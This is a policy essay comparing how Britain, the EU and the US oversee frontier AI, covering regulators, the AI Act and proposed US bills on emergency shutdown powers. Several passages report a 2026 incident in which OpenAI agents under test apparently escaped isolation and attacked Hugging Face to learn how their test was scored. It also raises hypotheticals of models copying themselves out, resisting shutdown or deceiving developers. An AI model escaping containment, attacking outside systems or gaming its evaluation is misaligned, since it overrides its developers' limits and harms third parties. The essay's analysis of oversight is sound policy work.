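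The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum brings together Britain's regulators for competition and consumer protection (the CMA), personal data (the ICO), communications (Ofcom) and finance (the FCA). They share research, form joint teams and try to give companies consistent advice. When Meta launched its personal AI agent, Muse, in Britain in 2026, the four worked together through the forum and each issued a statement. Meta also made its terms fairer to British consumers, according to Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*.

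That result is useful, but it concerned contract terms and marketing, which the CMA already had the power to police. The forum has no legal powers, and a member that disagrees can act separately. IET's *Peers call for major revamp to digital regulation in fast changing sector* reports that in 2021 a House of Lords committee worried that the forum lacked robust ways to settle conflicts between regulators, and wanted an independent chair to settle them. The forum's membership also limits what it can do about catastrophes, because none of the four regulates pathogens or defends the country against military threats.

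### A tester without powers

The AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023, fills part of that gap. It tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, often before release, and researches how to make them safer. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament in September 2026 that the institute's tests showed that the length of the cyber tasks frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024 (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*).

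The institute can test a model only if the developer agrees, and it has no power to require a repair or delay a release. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, notes that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access, the disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

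Having no powers may also help the institute. Companies have less to fear from showing embarrassing results to a tester that cannot fine them, and the institute can concentrate on hiring researchers instead of lawyers. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) credits the institute with keeping Britain in touch with American and Chinese progress, but describes its path as delicate now that calls for regulation are growing. The committee wants to keep the institute's expertise and add a separate regulator that can enforce rules. The testers would then not have to enforce rules themselves, but companies might still become less open if they expected the institute to pass its findings to the regulator.

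### The gaps critics found

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights began an inquiry into AI in July 2025 and questioned three regulators at a hearing in February 2026. At least 13 British regulators had some responsibility for AI, but none was dedicated to it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. The three at the hearing could not refuse a new AI product or require a company to seek approval first.

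The regulators complained more about money than about powers. The budget of the Equality and Human Rights Commission had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, which its chair said amounted to a 35% cut. To recover its earlier spending power, the commission would need about £26 million (£17.1 million ÷ 0.65). The regulators thought existing equality law largely covered discrimination by AI, and the ICO told the inquiry that the privacy problems were not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*.

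The Joint Committee on Human Rights disagreed. Its report of 14 September, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), found the law patchy and confused, and said that no single body coordinated the regulation of AI, despite the central function promised three years earlier. The committee's press release, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), adds that British law applies to AI mainly once it is in use. Most of the responsibility therefore falls on the organisations that use a system, even when only its designer could have prevented the harm. The release also says that regulators cannot test systems before release or stop dangerous ones. This is slightly too sweeping, since Britain does control the sale of medical devices that contain AI, but it is right about the general-purpose models underneath them.

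The committee called for a comprehensive AI law that would place stricter requirements on riskier systems, require prior approval for some and ban others. The bans would extend to the development of very powerful AI, such as artificial general intelligence, with the details to be settled after a public consultation. The committee also wanted a single independent statutory body to write codes of practice, monitor risks and punish companies that broke the rules.

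Most of the harms in the report are discrimination, invasions of privacy and decisions that people cannot challenge, which are serious but common enough for a regulator to learn from. The business committee's ten gaps are more relevant to catastrophic risk. They include weak controls on AI that a company is still testing, no compulsory reporting of incidents, no power to halt a release, and too few safeguards for models that nobody can recall once people have copied them. Developers assured the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but their thresholds differed and they judged their own compliance. The committee's proposed regulator could pause risky training and tests as well as releases, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The institute would supply evidence, ministers would decide which risks were acceptable,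 and the regulator would enforce those decisions.

### Objections to a single regulator, and the government's answer

The regulators at the February hearing wanted a stronger coordinating body instead. They argued that AI has so many uses that specialists in each field are best placed to oversee it. A member of the House of Lords who had served in the government that designed the 2023 approach also opposed a single regulator. The peer wanted existing regulators to balance AI's risks against their duties to support growth (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, warn that one body might impose the same rules on hospitals and law firms without understanding either.

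Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the human rights committee, replied by comparing AI to medicines, which no developed country would leave without a specific regulator. Her comparison works better for models than for their uses. Testing whether a model can help someone make a virus takes much the same skills whether a bank or a hospital will buy it, but judging whether a hospital should trust its diagnoses takes medical knowledge. So Britain could have one regulator for frontier models and leave the rest to the existing 13 regulators. Policy Connect's *An Ethical AI Future* proposes another compromise, in which a central body would have legal authority and lead the forum.

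The government accepted neither committee's plan in 2026. In May a minister defended the existing system by pointing out that many rules apply to AI at the point of use, and that a new law let the government bring unregulated chatbots under control (Westminster Brief). After the summer's incidents, Narayan (2026) told the business committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". The government's reply to the human rights committee was due on 14 November but had not appeared when campaigners wrote Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026). When the reply came, it did not commit the government to an AI bill, a new oversight body or legal powers for the institute. TRT Haber's *İngiliz Parlamentosu’ndan yapay zeka yasası çağrısı* reports that Alex Sobel, who chairs the human rights committee, has said that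 waiting to see what happens in such a fast-moving field means noticing the risks too late.

The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, sounded more worried about AI than his government's policy would suggest. At the end of November he warned that AI was approaching the point where it could improve itself without human control, and announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. The committee could settle arguments between ministers quickly, which the forum cannot do for regulators. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he also asked companies to be open about risks and offered them the institute's help in evaluating their models, though they could still decline it.

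### How the European Union split the task

The EU's AI Act assigns general-purpose AI models and the products that use them to different supervisors. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the models. All developers of general-purpose models must document how they built them. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for serious dangers, reduce them, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations.

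A code of practice from 2025 explains how to do this. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign must always consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation. One office therefore looks at biology and cybersecurity together, which the American framework of June 2026 does not require of anyone.

The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the European market. It can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act does not require a licence, so a developer can release a model without the Commission's approval.

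National authorities chosen by each country supervise most "high-risk" uses, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps run a power grid. Spain created a dedicated agency, while Ireland divided the work among existing regulators and had named fifteen by September 2025. The Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so the AI Office's oversight of models, though broad, does not cover these important uses.

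The AI Board connects the two levels. It has one representative from each member state, and the AI Office attends without a vote. The Board gives advice, helps national authorities work in the same way and discusses difficult cases. It resembles the British forum in that it can't overrule the Commission or a national authority, but differs in that the authorities represented on it have enforceable duties of their own.

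### When a product causes harm

Suppose a small French company builds a recruitment tool on an American developer's model, and the tool unfairly rejects thousands of applicants. Under the rules for high-risk systems, the company must report the incident to the authority in the country where it happened. That authority can investigate and order the company to correct the tool or take it off the market. If other countries are affected, the authority informs them and the Commission. Another country can object to the authority's decision within three months, and the Commission then settles the dispute.

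The fault may be in the model, which the national authority does not supervise and may not be able to inspect. If the authority needs information about the model to finish its investigation, it can ask the AI Office, which must send what it considers relevant within thirty days. The AI Office can also open its own case against the model's developer. Thirty days is reasonable for a biased recruitment tool but far too slow for an agent that is attacking hospitals, so in an emergency the authority and the AI Office would have to cooperate faster than the law requires. The Act leaves compensation mainly to the courts.

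Under this arrangement, each supervisor might blame the part that the other oversees. The national authority could treat the problem as a flaw in the model, while the AI Office could decide that the company in Lyon had used a sound model badly. The duty to share information makes this less likely, but neither body is responsible for both the model and its use, and oversight of StarLink maize failed in a similar way.

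### The 2026 amendment

The original Act let the AI Office supervise products whose maker had also built the underlying model, but did not say clearly whether national authorities kept their powers over those products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to make the AI Office the only supervisor of such products, and of AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Member states' governments wanted exceptions to keep national authorities in control where police, border guards, courts or financial firms were involved. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect in July 2026.

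It centralised power over the largest developers and left smaller companies mostly to national authorities. If the American developer sold its own recruitment tool, the AI Office would supervise both the tool and the model, and nobody would have to wait thirty days for information. But two nearly identical tools could then have different supervisors because different companies made them. The transfer also removes a second check, since a national authority that noticed a danger in the developer's tool would have to persuade the AI Office to act.

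The amendment also postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems, some to December 2027 and the rest to August 2028. The central half of the European system therefore began operating much earlier than the national half.

### Four months of enforcement powers

Developers of general-purpose models have had legal duties since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Developers whose models were on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission does not have to announce its requests for information, so outsiders cannot easily count them or tell how much pressure it is putting on companies.

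Even if the Commission had opened a case on the first day, a final decision by December would have been surprisingly fast, because it must gather evidence and let the company answer before imposing a fine. Under the EU's law on online platforms, it opened formal proceedings against X in December 2023 and issued its first fine two years later. At that speed, a case opened in August 2026 would end in August 2028. That delay may be acceptable for misleading advertising, but a dangerous model could cause harm long before then. Whether the Commission can get a developer to act early, perhaps under threat of an order, will matter more than the size of its fines.

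### Comparing the two

The EU and Britain have different numbers of regulators, and only the EU has binding rules for AI models. If European oversight worked better, those rules might be the reason, and a British regulator with the same rules might do equally well. Spain and Ireland would make a better comparison, because both apply the AI Act but Spain relies much more on a dedicated agency. Researchers could send similar complaints to authorities in both countries and see which complaints got lost, although this would only be informative once the Act's high-risk rules apply.

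The results of British and EU oversight are also hard to separate. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese and sell much the same models in both places. If the AI Security Institute finds a flaw and the developer fixes it, people in the EU benefit too, and a safeguard that the AI Office requires may protect people in Britain. A catastrophe could harm both, even if one had a better regulator.

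Britain and the EU also have limited power over developers based abroad. The EU can require a foreign developer to follow its rules in order to sell in its large market, but the developer can stay out of that market and release the model elsewhere. Britain's market is smaller, but companies have so far been willing to work with its testing body. Neither could be sure of stopping an experiment in a Californian data centre, and it is unclear how far the AI Act covers a model that a company uses only internally. The July attack on Hugging Face began during an internal test at OpenAI.

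## Proposals for who should oversee frontier AI

Members of Congress have proposed giving responsibility for frontier AI to the Commerce Department, the Department of Homeland Security, the Department of Energy or a new department. Researchers have suggested other designs that rely more on agencies warning one another. The United States has not tried any of these, so the proposals are evidence of how people reason about the problem, not of which arrangement would get better results.

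### Where to put an AI authority

Before the current bills were introduced, the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, compared three options for a new authority in its *AI Governance Authority Options Memo* (2023): a standalone agency, an office in an existing department and a unit in the White House. Existing regulators would keep an important role under each option. The new authority would help them decide which uses of AI have serious enough consequences to need rules, and would collect systems for review and send them to the right regulator.

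A standalone agency would keep experts and their experience in one place, and its work on AI wouldn't have to compete with a host department's older duties. But it would be the slowest and most expensive option, because it would need its own lawyers, computer systems and personnel office. It might also draw work away from regulators who understand particular industries. If those regulators kept the final decision, they might simply approve the agency's conclusions, in which case their review would add little protection. A one-page companion, *Options for an AI Governance Entity*, adds that a new agency could stop problems from falling between existing agencies but might struggle to hire staff.

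An office in an existing department would be cheaper and could use that department's legal powers. But the department might steer the office's work toward its own mission, and other agencies might not trust the office to be neutral. A White House unit would be more neutral but couldn't regulate companies directly. The memo also warned that such a unit couldn't make independent commissions follow its guidance. That objection is weaker now because *Trump v. Slaughter* lets the president dismiss most commissioners.

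The Special Competitive Studies Project treated staffing as a separate choice. Permanent employees would have fewer conflicts of interest but might lose touch with what companies were doing. Temporary fellows from industry would know more about recent work but might take a competitor's secrets back to their employers. Part-time contractors might not have enough hours for difficult reviews. A federally funded research centre could keep experts close to the government and charge companies for reviews, but it might also struggle to hire. All of these problems would arise in any of the three proposed locations, and CAISI's staff of about 30 suggests that they matter at least as much as the choice of location.

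In 2024 a group of senators led by Mitt Romney considered whether a new agency, an existing department or a coordinating body should oversee extreme AI risks.

### Warning and response

An AI authority would also need to learn about dangers and know whom to tell. In June 2024 researchers proposed an early-warning scheme based loosely on how security experts report software flaws, telling the people who can fix a flaw before telling the public. Developers, government testers and outside researchers would report dangerous AI capabilities to one coordinator in the government. The coordinator would pass serious reports to working groups of agencies, each covering one kind of danger and led by one agency.

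If a developer discovered before release that its model could break into the control systems of power stations, the coordinator would alert cyber defence agencies. They could then work with the developer to find and repair the weak points before attackers had a similar model. If a biological design tool became much better at designing pathogens, health and security agencies could follow its progress and start developing countermeasures.

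Naming a lead agency for each danger would help with the problem Buzbee identified, that agencies wait for one another to act. But the scheme's designers acknowledged that no agency was clearly responsible for some of the newer risks, such as models that act autonomously or deceive their developers. These risks are the hardest to assign because they don't match any agency's traditional work. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was an example.

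A mistake by the central coordinator could also affect every agency at once. If it wrongly dismissed 10% of serious reports, no agency would receive those reports through the scheme, however many had joined the working groups. The designers reduced this risk by leaving other channels open. They also wanted Congress to strengthen reporting requirements, but a lead agency that received an alarming report still couldn't delay a model's release without a separate legal power to do so.

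Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, finds that AI developers' policies set out when they will test a model, add safeguards or hold back a release, but rarely how they will work with other companies and the government if those measures fail. For example, a model might copy itself out of its developer's control but be unable to improve itself. The developer, its cloud provider and several agencies might only then begin to discuss seriously who should act, with the model still running.

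Mengesha thinks companies neglect preparations because each would pay for its own while everyone shared the benefit. A company that publishes exactly what it will do also has less room to bargain with regulators and competitors. Uncertainty makes this worse. In experimental games where players must together contribute enough to prevent a catastrophe, cooperation collapses when they don't know what level of danger would trigger it.

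One proposal is a Scenario Response Registry kept by a public authority. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and agencies would file plans saying what they would do in particular emergencies, what would make them act and what resources they would commit. The registry's staff would check the plans for gaps and conflicts. Participants might post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act as promised, and those with better plans might get easier access to government contracts.

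A scenario like the July breach would probably have revealed that nobody planned to take charge when a developer's test escaped. The registry would also let people compare plans before they agreed on how likely an emergency was. But a plan on file may not work in practice, and participants could neglect it as agencies have neglected memoranda. Mengesha argues that openness alone could still improve coordination. That's plausible for companies that want to cooperate, but bonds and penalties would need an authority able to collect them.

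### Three bills from 2026

The bills of 2026 go further because they would let the government stop a developer. Two were introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July: the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), by Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat), and the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), by Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican). In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a third bill, which they summarise in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

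| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary, through CISA | New cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence |
| Who advises | Commerce's own Under Secretary for AI Security (compulsory consultation) | Commerce Secretary and Director of National Intelligence (compulsory consultation) | Board of AI experts |
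| What triggers action | An imminent catastrophic risk | A serious incident that has already happened | A permanent ban on superintelligence, and a pause on other advanced AI until rules are ready |
| What the government could do | Suspend or restrict development, release or internal use | Order a company to restrict or shut down a system | Refuse approval, and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities or the destruction of a superintelligent system |

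Neither House bill requires concurrence for an emergency order, which fits what the redundancy models suggest for withdrawing a dangerous product.

The proposed **FRONTIER Act** covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the European Union's threshold for systemic risk. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. The largest would also need a private verifier, licensed by the government, to assess whether their models' benefits outweighed the catastrophic risks, which is difficult to judge because nobody knows the probability of a catastrophe.

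In an emergency, the Commerce Secretary could issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, without warning the company first if the danger was too urgent to wait. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding based on the facts at that time. To count as catastrophic, a risk would have to involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A company that defied an order could face penalties of up to $10 million a day for each violation.

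The bill would also make this the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Companies would deal with one authority, and officials would have less reason to improvise with old laws such as export controls. But no other department could stop a dangerous model that Commerce had missed.

The clause could make the two House bills conflict. If Congress passed both as introduced and Homeland Security ordered a shutdown, the company might argue in court that only Commerce had that power. Homeland Security could reply that it was responding to an incident rather than an imminent risk, but a court would need time to decide.

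The FRONTIER Act could also fail to cover some dangerous models as technology improves, because its new Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If a dangerous model needs 5 × 10²⁶ calculations today and better methods cut that by 90%, the next developer could build an equally dangerous one with 5 × 10²⁵. The bill would not cover the second model, and only Congress could change that.

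The FRONTIER Act creates the Under Secretary's post in its list of definitions and provides no general budget or staff for it. A critique on the forum LessWrong is titled *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*.

**The AI Kill Switch Act.** The bill is meant to ensure that developers can slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026). Homeland Security would require developers to maintain that ability and to report serious incidents within 15 days. The department could order a shutdown if, for example, a system had resisted being switched off or had unintentionally caused at least ten deaths or $100 million of economic damage.

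The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, if the company offering them to others earned at least $500 million from them the previous year. Homeland Security would have to update these definitions every year, so it could respond to cheaper training methods more easily than Commerce could. But Rep. Lieu's office acknowledges that the bill doesn't cover open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves, so the original developer can't switch off every copy.

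Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI until a new department has rules and a review process. Developers would then need federal approval before deploying advanced systems, and violators could face up to 20 years in prison, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Sanders argues in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* that a few chief executives should not write their own rules when humanity's future is at stake.

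Much would depend on the definition of superintelligence. Sanders and Casar include systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and those that could disempower humanity. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists narrower criteria, including an AI's ability to enter secured systems without authorisation and to keep running when someone tries to shut it down. If either ability alone were enough, some existing models might already be illegal.

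The House bills could change before Congress votes on them. *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that would let states keep stricter AI laws, but that she had not released the text a week later. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that her version would also expand incident reporting and require audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. None of the reported changes would move the emergency power out of Commerce.

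### The July breach under each bill

The three bills would have treated the attack on Hugging Face differently. The FRONTIER Act would require a developer to report a "loss of control" within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has happened. The bill doesn't define the phrase, but the requirement probably covers the breach because the bill doesn't exempt tests.

OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. If the reporting period began then, OpenAI would have had until 23 July to report, but it went public on 21 July. The deadline would therefore have done little to speed up disclosure, but Commerce would have received a compulsory report and could have demanded a new assessment from OpenAI's verifier. The earlier assessments would have mattered more for prevention, because a verifier that examined internal testing might have noticed that the agents were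 poorly isolated.

An emergency order would have been harder to justify. The bill lets Commerce stop internal use of a model, so the secretary could have acted against an unreleased OpenAI model, but only by showing an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test was scored. The secretary could have argued that agents able to escape and cooperate might soon do something much worse, but a court might have wanted stronger evidence, as the judge did when she cancelled MetLife's designation.

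The AI Kill Switch Act might not have applied. It excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills. Homeland Security could have argued that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and that the agents had left theirs. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could have relied on that phrase.

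The model was also unreleased, and the bill concerns companies that offer their systems to others. Homeland Security might have argued that the bill already covered OpenAI because of the models it sold, and that OpenAI's duties extended to an expensive internal model. Broadband Breakfast lists whether the bill would cover such an incident as an open question. The text may fit the breach badly because Lieu's staff prepared it before Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The draft is time-stamped 13 July.

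If a Department of Artificial Intelligence had already existed, it would have had the clearest responsibility. It would monitor models at every stage and supervise the removal of capabilities such as carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. Sen. Bernie Sanders cited the escaped agents in his office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. But the department could learn whether a model was good at hacking only by testing it, as OpenAI was doing, so its supervision would have prevented the attack only if its inspectors had been better than OpenAI at containing the agents.

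### A new agency or a coordinating body

A new department would need time to hire people and write rules. Britain's AI Security Institute has found that the length of cyber tasks frontier models can complete doubles every five months. If that pace continued and the department took two years to set up, the tasks would become about 28 times as long (2^(24/5)) in that time.

Sanders and Casar would pause advanced development until their proposed department was ready, so the length of the pause would depend partly on who ran the department. A president could end the pause early with weak rules or extend it by letting the work drag on. Existing departments could start sooner, though not immediately. The FRONTIER Act would give Commerce 180 days to write its main rules, and many of the duties on large developers would begin at least a year after the bill became law. CISA, which would handle the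 shutdown orders, is already understaffed.

Regulatory capture is a danger with any design. A department that dealt only with AI would regulate a handful of rich companies and probably hire many of its experts from them. But unlike the Atomic Energy Commission, it would have no duty to promote the industry. The Commerce Department does promote American business, and the FRONTIER Act would leave the emergency decision to its secretary personally. Lau and colleagues report that in November 2026 House Democrats were investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with the family of the current secretary, Howard Lutnick, had influenced his decisions about chip exports. The investigation doesn't prove that they did, but it shows how easily a decision by one official can raise doubts about his motives.

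Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would also choose their own verifiers, so a verifier might fear losing a client. However, it would have to send each report to Commerce and the company at the same time. It could lose its licence for missing serious problems, but nobody could sue it over a catastrophe unless it had committed wilful misconduct.

Crowell & Moring report that newly elected senator Abdul El-Sayed has proposed an independent AI safety agency. But since *Trump v. Slaughter*, independence would probably do little to protect its leaders from political pressure.

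A new agency would also duplicate some existing expertise. The NSA knows about cyberattacks, the health agencies about pathogens and the Energy Department about nuclear weapons. A 2025 bill from Senator Josh Hawley would have put mandatory testing of advanced AI in the Energy Department, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). All of these agencies would compete for the same few AI specialists. Some duplication would be justified if the new agency used different methods and could catch what the others missed, but not if it only repeated the NSA's opinion.

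A coordinating body avoids most of the delay and duplication. The early-warning scheme, for instance, would need only a small staff and could use specialists where they already work. But the body would have no power over a company that refused to cooperate, and an agency that received its warning could still decide that the problem was someone else's responsibility. Trump's Super Intelligence Force also lacks power over companies that refuse to cooperate.

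Congress could address some of the objections to a new agency by giving an existing department temporary emergency powers while the agency hires staff, and by restricting officials from moving straight to the companies they regulate. A coordinating body's lack of power is harder to fix, because it becomes a regulator if Congress lets it give orders to developers. It is easier to fix the problem of no agency being responsible for a danger, since a law can name one lead agency for each danger and another for anything that doesn't fit. A new department would need similar arrangements, because the FBI would still investigate crimes and the Defense Department would still control military systems.

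### Committees with the same problem

Congress divides AI among its own committees in much the same way. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to both its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science, Space, and Technology Committee, each for the parts within its jurisdiction, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act would amend a homeland security law, and it went to the Homeland Security Committee. When members choose between Commerce and Homeland Security as the regulator, they therefore also help choose which committees will oversee that regulator.

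A select committee on AI could bring these discussions together. In October 2026 Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become House speaker in January after the Democrats won the midterm elections, declined to rule one out. But the next month some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report cited by Lau and colleagues. Freeman and Rossi would expect this. The leaders could also argue that their committees have more experience, and that a select committee might only be able to hold hearings, leaving the older committees to write the laws.

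The Senate hasn't settled the question either. Chris Van Hollen, who supported a joint committee of both chambers, lost the contest for Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer on 1 December. Schumer had not said what he thought of the idea. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported three days later that lawmakers had not decided whether to create a new Senate committee or whether to let federal rules override state ones, and had no clear consensus on what a final law should contain. Lieu wanted Congress to pass his bill before the session ended on 3 January, when any bill that hasn't passed lapses and has to be reintroduced.
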